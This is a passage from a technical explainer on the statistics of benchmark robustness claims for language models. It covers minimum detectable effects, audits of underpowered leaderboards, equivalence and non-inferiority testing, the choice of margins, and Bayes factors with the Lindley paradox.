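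The size of the problem depends on the benchmark. On one safety benchmark, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular items added another 16.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that needs no judge, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. These figures describe scores in a single condition. In a robustness study, equal leniency in both conditions cancels out, but a judge adds error to the estimated effect if it reacts to the perturbation, for example by marking down answers that repeat a typo from the question.

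Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its leaderboard intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Those intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models that Messing examined, but when he included variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that runs the agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16. He advises readers to treat an interval based only on repeated runs as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

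An understated standard error can lead to false claims of an effect and false claims of robustness. It can make a chance difference statistically significant, and it makes the largest plausible loss, taken from the end of the confidence interval, look smaller than it is.

### The minimum detectable effect

Researchers can calculate a study's minimum detectable effect before running it. The calculation begins with the threshold for significance, which is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly at this threshold, about half of all studies would find a significant effect, because the estimate falls on either side of the true effect equally often. To raise this share to 80%, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors from zero, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Adding the two distances gives

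minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24. In the running example, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is 5.9 points with 250 items, 3.0 with 1,000, 1.3 with 5,000 and 0.9 with 10,000. Only the 10,000-item benchmark could reliably detect a loss of 1 point.

Researchers can also turn the formula around to plan a benchmark:

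items needed = 2.80² × churn / effect²

where the effect is a proportion, such as 0.01 for 1 point. At 11.2% churn, detecting a 1-point loss with 80% power takes about 8,800 items. Miller gives an example in which detecting a 3-point difference between models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That may be enough for comparing models, but many robustness claims concern smaller effects.

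If adding questions is impossible, sampling several answers to each question can help detect smaller effects. In another of Miller's examples, with a 198-question benchmark, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Some standard power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, so users planning a paired study may multiply the calculated sample size by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. Kotawala found that, with three of five widely used formulas and tools, this correction gives about half the required number of items, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

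When researchers test many perturbations, correcting for the number of tests increases the minimum detectable effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, so the minimum detectable effect for the 1,000-item study rises from 3.0 to 4.3 points. The correction reduces false positives, but it also makes null results more common. A result of "no significant effects after correction" is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a result of no significant effects without correction.

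In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied such a correction to the published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions, covering all 36 possible comparisons between models. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, including a gap of 1.3 points that would have had a p-value of about 0.02 without the correction. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, and a paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

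### Audits of existing benchmarks

Language researchers were comparing models on test sets that were too small long before current systems existed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated minimum detectable effects for GLUE, then a standard benchmark of language tasks, and compared them with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new best result.

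| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements they examined had adequate power. They also point out that studies with low power tend to exaggerate the size of the significant effects they find. Small robustness studies can therefore miss many harmful perturbations and overstate the harm of those they detect.

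A more recent audit by Kotawala covers two public leaderboards. One part compares five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, which gives 40 pairs. A pair counts as unresolved if the observed gap is smaller than the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. Eleven of the 40 pairs were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, and adjusting for subject categories raised that number to six.

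A gap can be statistically significant and still be "unresolved", a label that applies to any gap smaller than 2.80 standard errors (a p-value above about 0.005). One pair had a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. This was barely significant by one test (p = 0.049), but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to resolve a gap of that size. Kotawala also stresses that an unresolved pair may still differ. Many leaderboards are too small to rank close competitors or to show that a perturbation lowers a model's score by less than a point or two.

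### Power calculated from the observed effect

The formula for observed power, also called post-hoc power, shows why it adds nothing to the p-value. Let z be the size of the observed effect divided by its standard error. Then

observed power = Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96)

Here Φ is the same function as in the severity formula. The only quantity the formula takes from the study is z, which also determines the p-value. The table compares observed power with the power to detect a 2-point loss, a size chosen without reference to the result.

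| Items | p-value | Observed power | Power to detect a 2-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.71 | 7% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 12% | 47% |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 39% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

Observed power is about 50% when the p-value is exactly 0.05, and lower for any non-significant result. As the University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains, researchers sometimes cite low observed power to suggest that a larger sample would have revealed the effect they expected. But any clearly non-significant result has low observed power, however large the study. The 5,000-item benchmark had an observed power of 39%, even though it had ample power to detect a 2-point loss.

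In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) documented how widely researchers recommended using power calculations to interpret non-significant results, and called the approach "fundamentally flawed".

Calculating power after a study is a mistake when the calculation uses the observed effect, but the timing alone does not make it wrong. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics are too quick to treat power analysis as always desirable before a study and always suspect after it. It is reasonable to ask what power a published benchmark had to detect a 2-point loss, provided that a loss of that size matters for reasons independent of the observed result.

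Even then, the confidence interval is usually more informative once the results are in. A blog post on Hoenig and Heisey's article, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), calls the detectable effect a decent guide to the uncertainty of a null result but considers the interval much better. Observed losses of 0.8 and 2.0 points on 1,000 items have about the same minimum detectable effect, but their intervals are −2.9 to +1.3 and −4.1 to +0.1 points. Only the first interval excludes a 3-point loss.

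### Why "not significant with 80% power" does not establish equivalence

Under Cohen's procedure, a non-significant result supports a claim of no effect if the study had high power to detect the largest effect that would count as negligible. This is better than relying on a non-significant result alone because it excludes very small studies, but it still has two flaws.

Inferring robustness from a null result can have a high error rate, even when the study meets its power requirement. Suppose researchers treat any loss smaller than 3 points as negligible and require 80% power to detect a 3-point loss. If the true loss is exactly 3 points, a study that just meets this requirement will give a null result 20% of the time, and the researchers will wrongly declare the loss negligible. If they accept only a 5% risk of falsely claiming an effect, this risk of falsely claiming robustness is four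 times as high.

The other flaw is that the procedure penalises precision. The table shows the largest observed loss that researchers could still call negligible under the power rule and under a rule that requires the whole 95% interval to lie within 3 points of zero.

| Items | Largest loss accepted by the power rule (points) | Largest loss accepted by the interval rule (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | None (too little power) | None (interval too wide) |
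| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Under the power rule, an observed loss of 2 points on 1,000 items counts as negligible, although the confidence interval extends to a loss of 4.1 points. An observed loss of 0.8 points on 10,000 items fails the rule, even though its interval extends only to 1.5 points. With a large enough benchmark, a robustness claim would almost never pass the rule unless the true effect were exactly zero.

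Drug regulators faced the same problem when deciding whether two versions of a medicine were equivalent. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared the power rule with two one-sided tests and recommended the tests, which check directly whether the effect lies within the permitted range. Like the interval rule, these tests place the burden of proof on whoever claims equivalence, so an imprecise study cannot pass just because it found no difference.

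## Equivalence margins and equivalence tests

Fitzgerald (2025), in *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, points out that researchers who use an ordinary significance test to support a claim of no effect start by assuming that they are right. An equivalence test instead starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin, and researchers can claim robustness only if the data are clearly incompatible with that assumption. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of methods for shrinking models, committed to this standard in its registered plan: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

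### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Schuirmann recommended to drug regulators. It has one test for each end of the margin, m, because an effect can be too large in either direction.

The lower test tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is −m or worse. Its test statistic is the distance from the estimate to the lower end of the margin, measured in standard errors:

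z (lower) = (estimate + m) / standard error

The upper test tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is +m or more:

z (upper) = (m − estimate) / standard error

Each test rejects its hypothesis at the 5% level if z is greater than 1.645. Researchers conclude that the effect is negligible only if both tests reject. They usually report the larger of the two p-values as the TOST p-value, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) does.

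The 1,000-item study found a loss of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.06. With a margin of 2 points, the upper test gives z = 2.8/1.06 = 2.65 and a p-value of 0.004, so the study rules out a gain of 2 points. The lower test gives z = 1.2/1.06 = 1.13 and a p-value of 0.13, so the study does not rule out a loss of 2 points. The TOST p-value is therefore 0.13, and the study has not established equivalence. The lower test's p-value equals one minus 0.87, the severity of the claim that the loss is smaller than 2 points.

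*The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared the success rates of two AI set-ups on 40 tasks, using an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. In one version of the analysis, the estimated effect was −10.00 points, exactly at the edge of the margin, so the TOST p-value was 0.50.

### Why a 90% interval gives a 5% error rate

The lower test rejects when the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −m. The upper test rejects when the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below +m. Both reject exactly when the whole range

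estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

lies inside the margin. With enough items, this range is the 90% confidence interval, so a reader can carry out TOST by checking whether that interval fits between −m and +m.

Using a 90% interval to test equivalence limits the risk of a false claim of equivalence to 5%. The interval misses the true effect 10% of the time, but half of those misses are on each side, and only one side can lead to a false claim. If the true loss is exactly 2 points, the study wrongly claims equivalence only when the whole interval lies on the zero side of 2 points, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie inside the margin limits the risk to 2.5%.

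The table applies a margin of ±2 points to the running example.

| Items | 90% confidence interval (points) | p-value, lower test | p-value, upper test | Equivalent within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −4.3 to +2.7 | 0.29 | 0.09 | Not established |
| 1,000 | −2.5 to +0.9 | 0.13 | 0.004 | Not established |
| 5,000 | −1.6 to −0.02 | 0.006 | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| 10,000 | −1.35 to −0.25 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Yes |

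Unlike significance alone, the equivalence test favours the larger studies, which provide the better evidence of robustness.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Many robustness claims are only about drops in performance. If a user wants to know whether typos will make a model worse, an improvement does no harm, so the lower test is enough. This is called a non-inferiority test. Clinical researchers use it to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an existing one.

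When a perturbation raises the score, a result can show non-inferiority without showing equivalence. Suppose the gain on 5,000 items is 1.5 points, with a 90% interval of +0.7 to +2.3. This shows that the model is non-inferior within 2 points, but not that its scores are equivalent within 2 points. The difference matters when comparing scores from two versions of a benchmark, because rewording that makes questions easier will inflate the scores of models tested on the reworded version. Researchers should therefore decide which claim to test before they see the direction of the effect.

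### Four possible verdicts

An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test answer different questions, and a study can report both. The combinations give four verdicts.

| Verdict | 95% interval includes zero? | 90% interval inside ±2 points? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | 0.8-point loss on 5,000 items |
| Equivalent, with a significant effect | No | Yes | 0.8-point loss on 10,000 items |
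| Inconclusive | Yes | No | 0.8-point loss on 250 or 1,000 items |
| Significant effect, not shown to be negligible | No | No | 3.0-point loss on 1,000 items |

The 5,000-item study is a borderline case. Its 90% interval just excludes zero, but its 95% interval, which determines significance, includes it.

A significant effect is compatible with a robustness claim, as the 10,000-item study shows. Yet some researchers run an equivalence test only after an ordinary test is non-significant. Fitzgerald objects that anyone who followed this procedure exactly would never run equivalence tests on large datasets, where even trivial effects are significant.

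A result is inconclusive when it neither shows an effect nor rules out one that matters. The right response is to collect more data or make a weaker claim.

A significant effect that fails the equivalence test may still be smaller than the margin. For the 3.0-point loss on 1,000 items, the 95% interval runs from −5.1 to −0.9, so the true loss could still be negligible. On 10,000 items, the same loss would have an interval of −3.7 to −2.3, entirely beyond the margin, which would show that the loss is too large to ignore. Fitzgerald recommends routinely checking for this outcome with three-sided testing, which adds to the equivalence test one test for losses beyond the margin and another for gains beyond it, each at the 2.5% level.

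### How many items an equivalence claim needs

A study of a harmless perturbation can fail an equivalence test because it has too few items. Researchers can calculate in advance how many items they need.

Suppose the true effect is zero. The study passes if its estimate falls within m − 1.645 standard errors of zero. The middle 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of its mean, so for an 80% chance of passing, the margin must equal 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. The square of the standard error is approximately churn / n, which gives

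items needed = 2.93² × churn / m²

with churn and m as proportions. At 11.2% churn and a margin of 2 points, this is about 2,400 items. A non-inferiority test would need about 1,700.

If the true effect is not zero, the estimate tends to fall nearer to one end of the margin. With a true loss of 0.8 points, the nearer end is only 1.2 points away, and the other end is so distant that it hardly matters. An 80% chance of passing then requires the 1.2 points to equal 1.645 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard errors:

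items needed = 2.49² × churn / (m − size of the true effect)²

This gives about 4,800 items, twice as many as for an effect of zero. The table shows how quickly the required number grows as the true loss approaches the margin.

| True loss (points) | Margin of ±1 point | Margin of ±2 points | Margin of ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,600 | 2,400 | 1,100 |
| 0.8 | 173,000 | 4,800 | 1,400 |
| 1.5 | Not possible | 27,700 | 3,100 |

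Researchers who plan for an effect of exactly zero will therefore often end up with too few items, since most perturbations probably do something.

Even if the perturbation had no effect, a test on the 1,000-item benchmark would have only a 19% chance of establishing equivalence within 2 points. With fewer than about 760 items, the 90% interval is more than 4 points wide and cannot fit inside the margin, so a failed equivalence test is no evidence that the model is fragile.

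### Choosing the margin

The main weakness of equivalence testing is that the choice of margin can decide the result. The 5,000-item study passes at a margin of 2 points but fails at 1.5, and the 10,000-item study passes at 1.5 but fails at 1. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), which examines disputed margins in clinical trials, notes that a margin that is too small greatly reduces the test's power, while one that is too large makes the claim of equivalence meaningless.

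The best justification for an equivalence margin is the consequences of an error. A company that would switch models over a 1-point difference in accuracy cannot treat a 2-point loss as negligible. Different users can therefore reasonably want different margins for the same benchmark.

Recent studies of language models often justify their margins on other grounds. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human annotators. These reasons show that a 3-point difference would be hard to notice in a single passage, but not that it would be harmless. A consistent 3-point loss over thousands of passages is a real decline in quality, even if two annotators typically disagree by more than that about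 any one of them.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight similar models with one another and chose an equivalence margin of 5 points because the gap between these models and another group was 30 to 48 points. A difference of less than 5 points is small next to that gap but can still matter to someone choosing among the eight.

When a study uses a null result to argue against a theory, the margin should be smaller than the effect the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues found that encouraging models to reason for longer barely helped on hard puzzles. They used a margin of 5 points, which was also their threshold for an effect of the models' preferences rather than their abilities. They acknowledge that equivalence within 5 points is compatible with a preference effect at the threshold, and they rely more on a separate result of 0.9 points from additional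 training.

Sometimes no record survives of why a margin was chosen. *The Organization of Inference* documented its 10-point margin in an internal protocol, but its archived materials contained no justification based on costs or power.

#### Margins chosen after the data

Any study can pass an equivalence test if researchers choose the margin after seeing the results. The smallest margin that passes is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In the running example, that distance is 4.3 points with 250 items, 2.5 with 1,000, 1.6 with 5,000 and 1.35 with 10,000.

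These figures are still useful if authors describe them correctly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest passing margin for each of its null results but calls it an "exclusion bound", meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. It does not claim equivalence, and it calls a result inconclusive when the bound is too large to count as negligible. For example, one replication had an estimated effect of −0.08 standard deviations but a bound of 0.43. Readers can compare the bound with the margin that suits their own purpose.

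Fitzgerald warns that researchers may adjust a margin until their results pass. He recommends letting other people set it, for example by surveying independent experts or the people the decision affects. Reporting results for several margins also helps. The translation study gives results for 5 and 7 points as well as 3, and the response drift study gives results for 3 and 7 points as well as 5.

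#### The same margin at different scores

The same margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase in errors when the baseline score is higher. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, its error rate rises from 30% to 32%, an increase of one fifteenth. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and a hospital or bank that relies on the model would be unlikely to consider it robust.

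The margin can instead be defined as a relative increase in errors. Allowing 10% more errors gives a margin of 3 points at a baseline accuracy of 70% but only 0.2 points at 98%. With a 0.2-point margin, an equivalence test needs about 43,000 items for 80% power, even if only 2% of results change and the true effect is zero.

A very low score has little room to fall. A model that scores 1% can drop by at most 1 point, so with a 2-point margin it will appear robust to anything.

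Small losses can also accumulate. If an agent must complete 50 independent steps to finish a task, and its success rate at each step falls from 99% to 98%, its chance of finishing falls from 61% to 36%. A margin that is reasonable for single questions may be far too wide for a task with many steps.

### Three studies and their margins

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* (ICML 2026) gives an example of a well-supported null result. Companies that provide access to language models often reveal the probabilities of only the most likely next tokens (words or word fragments). The study tested whether this truncation distorts calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on multiple-choice questions, using a margin of 0.02 fixed in advance. In four self-hosted set-ups, truncation changed the calibration error by at most 0.00006, less than 1/300 of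 the margin.

The result also has a mathematical explanation. The study measured confidence by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, so truncation can have an effect only by removing some of those letters from the list.

*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and says that the equivalence test proves "the effect is zero". The test shows only that the effect is smaller than 0.02. The result also does not extend to other tasks, such as open-ended writing, where a list of the top 20 tokens omitted more than 1% of the probability for about one token in five.

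The ICML paper applied the same method to three other comparisons, using 198 difficult science questions and a margin of 0.015 in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts. All three were inconclusive. For one of them, a change of temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero, so the direction of the effect was clear, but not whether it was negligible. The paper could have reported the other two as further evidence of robustness if it had followed the older practice of treating non-significance as agreement. The method also detected large effects. Changing how token probabilities were combined into one confidence score changed the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29.

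A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) changed the model itself, training versions with five routing designs and comparing their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. All ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but only five were with a margin of 0.02. Six pairs differed significantly even though they were equivalent at the wider margin. The 90% interval for the most different pair ran from −0.030 to −0.017, just reaching the end of that margin.

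The main result therefore depends on whether a difference of 0.03 is negligible. Ternovtsii and Bilak justify this margin with two comparisons from their own experiments. Retraining one design with a different random seed changed its loss by 0.013, and a conventional router beat the best of the five designs by 0.033. But they treat the router's advantage as a real improvement, and it is barely larger than the margin. The 90% interval for that advantage, 0.025 to 0.041, includes values they would call negligible.

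The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They come from resampling 50 batches of test text and typically extend about 0.008 on either side, which is less than the change from retraining that one design. They therefore describe these particular trained models better than they describe the designs. Three training runs per design gave similar averages, which is reassuring, but on three question-answering benchmarks only one of nine comparisons was equivalent within 2 points. The models scored close to chance on those benchmarks, so these results are weak evidence for or against equivalence.

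*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles in English and Korean. For eight types of puzzle, the change of language should not affect the difficulty. The study analysed the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, and all 12 were equivalent across the two languages within a prespecified margin of 10 points. The differences ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English.

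Choi and colleagues based their 10-point margin on how they built the benchmark. They had tuned the puzzles until a reference model scored within 10 points of a target, such as 50% for medium difficulty, and they reasoned that the benchmark could not resolve a language effect smaller than that. The margin therefore reflects how precisely they could control difficulty, not how large a disadvantage would matter to someone using Korean. It is larger than the 7.6-point gap in English between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the three leading commercial models they tested.

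On three puzzle types with matching items in both languages, four models showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points; three did better in English and one in Korean. Choi and colleagues call such results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" and note that equivalence within 10 points does not imply equal accuracy. If the 2,400 puzzles in each language are treated as independent, their published scores imply that ten of the 12 models would pass at a margin of 5 points and none at 2. The data therefore support a claim that the language effect is small for most of these models, but not that it is negligible by the standard of the running example.

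### Claims about every model

A paper can conclude that "all models are invariant" only if every model passes the equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that at least one model has an effect at least as large as the margin, and it cannot be rejected if the result for even one model is inconclusive.

Requiring every model to pass makes a correction for multiple tests unnecessary. If one model's true effect is at the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all the models pass is also at most 5%. Choi and colleagues still applied a correction, which is appropriate for claims about which individual models passed, and all 12 models still passed.

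Requiring every model to pass an equivalence test lowers the study's power. If 12 models each have an 80% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is only 7%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power for each model. In the running example, with a true effect of zero and a margin of 2 points, that takes about 4,500 items instead of 2,400.

An equivalence test on the average effect across models does not show that each model's effect is within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* tested the average of ten models' differences, which supports a conclusion about the average, but individual models' differences could still lie outside the margin.

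It is even harder to show that several systems are all equivalent, because two systems that are each equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other. If A is within 5 points of B and B is within 5 points of C, A and C may be almost 10 points apart. The eight models in the study of response drift form 28 pairs, and all 28 must pass an equivalence test to show that the eight are equivalent. Five of Ternovtsii and Bilak's ten pairs passed at the 0.02 margin, which does not establish that their five designs are equivalent.

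### An audit of null claims in economics

In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald measured how often published null results would pass an equivalence test. He found 279 claims of no effect based on non-significant results in the abstracts of articles published in five leading economics journals from 2020 to 2023. More than 72% of these claims had no qualification, such as a mention of statistical significance or the size of the estimate. He then reanalysed 876 estimates behind 135 claims whose data were public.

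He used two generous margins, a correlation of 0.1 (larger than over a quarter of published effects in economics) and 0.2 standard deviations. Depending on the margin and the method of analysis, 36% to 63% of the estimates behind the average claim failed the equivalence tests, mostly because they were imprecise rather than because the estimated effects were large. These failures show that the data were too weak to support the claims, not that the claims were false.

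One of the articles reported a trial with about 400 people in Chennai, India, that increased sleep by 27 minutes a night. According to its abstract, the extra sleep had "no detectable effects" on cognition, productivity, decision making or well-being. In Fitzgerald's reanalysis, 28% of the null estimates failed equivalence tests with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, and 71% failed with a margin of 0.1 in correlation.

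Fitzgerald also surveyed 62 researchers, and the median respondent considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable but expected one of 35% to 38%. To bring the actual rate down to an acceptable level, economists would have to treat a correlation of 0.317 as practically zero, although that is larger than nearly three quarters of the effects published in their field.

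## Bayes factors and the probability of a negligible effect

An equivalence test limits how often researchers wrongly claim that an effect is negligible, but it does not give the probability that the effect is negligible. To calculate that probability, researchers need a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible effect was before the study. Some Bayesian methods use the prior to compare "no effect" with "some effect", while others use it to estimate the effect and then check the result against the equivalence margin.

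### The Bayes factor for no effect

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For a null result, the usual hypotheses are that the true effect is exactly zero and that it is not. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no effect multiplies the odds of no effect by 4, so a reader who started with even odds would end with a probability of 80%. A factor below 1 favours some effect, and a factor near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. A factor of 3 is "substantial" evidence and a factor of 10 is "strong", by a convention that goes back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys.

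"Some effect" covers effects of every size, so the analyst has to state how plausible each size is. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of s points, which puts about two thirds of the probability within s points of zero. The formula given by Pawel and colleagues then becomes

Bayes factor for no effect = sqrt(1 + s²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × s²/(s² + SE²))

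where SE is the standard error and z is the estimate divided by SE. The square root grows as the alternative becomes wider relative to the standard error. The exponential shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero. For the 0.8-point loss on 1,000 items with s = 5, the two parts are 4.83 and 0.76, and their product is 3.7.

| Items | p-value | s = 2 points | s = 5 points | s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
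| 250 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1.7 |

The 1,000-item result is very weak evidence for no effect if s is 2 points, but substantial evidence if s is 5 or 10. A larger s favours the null because the alternative then gives more probability to large effects, which fit the data badly. With s = 2, 68% of the probability lies within 2 points of zero, the range that contains the estimate. With s = 10, only 16% lies in that range, and almost a third lies more than 10 points from zero.

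The effects of similar perturbations are a reasonable guide to s. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point on average. Setting s = 10 would therefore be hard to defend for a test of paraphrases, and it would make the evidence for robustness look stronger than it is.

### Lindley's paradox

With 10,000 items, the loss is statistically significant (p = 0.017), yet the Bayes factor for s = 5 is 0.87, which is almost no evidence either way. With s = 10, the data slightly favour no effect.

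The disagreement grows if the benchmark gets larger while the p-value stays the same. On a million items with the same churn, an observed loss of 0.08 points would also have a p-value of 0.017, but the Bayes factor for s = 5 would favour no effect by 8.6 to 1. This is Lindley's paradox, which Dennis Lindley described in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, trace it to earlier work by Jeffreys.

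When s is much larger than the standard error, the formula simplifies to

Bayes factor for no effect ≈ (s / SE) × exp(−z²/2)

A fixed p-value means a fixed z, so only the standard error changes, and the Bayes factor grows with the square root of the number of items.

The two methods disagree because they make different comparisons. A loss of 0.08 points on a million items is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would be unlikely if the true effect were zero, but even less likely under an alternative that gives effects this close to zero a probability of only 1.3%. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) explains this as the difference between judging the alternative by its best-fitting value and judging it by its average. On 10,000 items, the data are 17 times as probable under a true loss of exactly 0.8 points as under no effect. This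 advantage disappears when the probability is averaged over all the effects that s = 5 allows.

Lindley's original version left out the width of the prior. The statistician Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that the width belongs in the formula and makes the result much more arbitrary. Collecting more data usually reduces the prior's influence on an estimate of an effect, but doubling s still doubles the Bayes factor in a large study.

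Physicists can have good reasons to test whether an effect is exactly zero, since, as Cousins notes, they often take seriously the possibility that a null hypothesis holds far more precisely than they can measure. Robustness claims seldom depend on an effect of exactly zero, so a more useful hypothesis is that the effect lies within the margin. With s = 5, the 10,000-item data are over 10,000 times as probable if the effect is within 2 points of zero as if it is larger.

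### The probability that the effect lies within the margin

The calculation is simplest with a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible before the study. After the 1,000-item study, the effect has a normal probability distribution centred on −0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.06. About 12.8% of the distribution lies below −2 points and 0.4% lies above +2, so the probability that the effect is negligible is 87%.

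The 12.8% and 0.4% are also the p-values of the two one-sided tests in TOST. With a flat prior, requiring a 95% probability of a negligible effect is slightly stricter than TOST, because the two p-values must add up to less than 5%, while TOST only requires each to be below 5%.

The next table shows how the probability of an effect within 2 points depends on the prior.

| Prior | Before the study | After 250 items | After 1,000 items | After 5,000 items |
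|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 points | 68% | 82% | 93% | Over 99% |
| s = 5 points | 31% | 67% | 88% | Over 99% |
| s = 10 points | 16% | 63% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Flat | Not defined | 62% | 87% | Over 99% |

With 250 items, the prior still strongly affects the probability that the effect is negligible, but with 5,000 it hardly does. The Bayes factor for an effect of exactly zero still depends on the prior even with 5,000 items.

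A Bayes factor can also compare effects inside the margin with effects outside it. It equals the odds of a negligible effect after the study divided by the odds before the study. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) uses a similar relation to compute Bayes factors from the output of standard Bayesian software. For 1,000 items, this factor is 16 with s = 5 and 36 with s = 10, mostly because a negligible effect has a lower probability before the study when s = 10. The probabilities after the study are almost the same.

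#### The region of practical equivalence

Bayesian statisticians often call the range inside the margin the region of practical equivalence. John Kruschke's *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018) sets out a decision rule that compares this region with the 95% highest density interval. The interval contains 95% of the probability, and every value in it has a higher probability density than any value outside. The analyst accepts the null value for practical purposes if the whole interval lies inside the region, rejects it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise withholds judgement.

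With a flat prior, this interval is the same as the 95% confidence interval in the running example. At a margin of 2 points, the rule is therefore inconclusive for the 1,000-item study, while the 5,000-item study meets its criterion for accepting the null value.

In *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024) object that the verdict can depend on the scale of measurement. In their fictional example, a hamster correctly judges whether cheese is safe 32 times out of 47, and its owners treat a success rate between 47% and 53% as guessing. Measured as a probability, the interval runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, so the owners conclude that the hamster is not guessing. Measured as odds, the interval starts at 1.02, below the guessing range's upper limit of 1.128, so they withhold judgement. The data and the prior are the same, but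 the interval contains the values with the highest density, and changing the scale changes the density. Etz and colleagues recommend intervals based on quantiles, such as the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, or tests based directly on probability. The 87% figure avoids this problem because it stays the same when the effect and the margin are converted to another scale.

#### An application to comparing classifiers

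In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) applied the probability rule to classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 data sets, making 540 comparisons. They treated a difference in accuracy of less than 1 percentage point as negligible and required a probability above 95% for any verdict.

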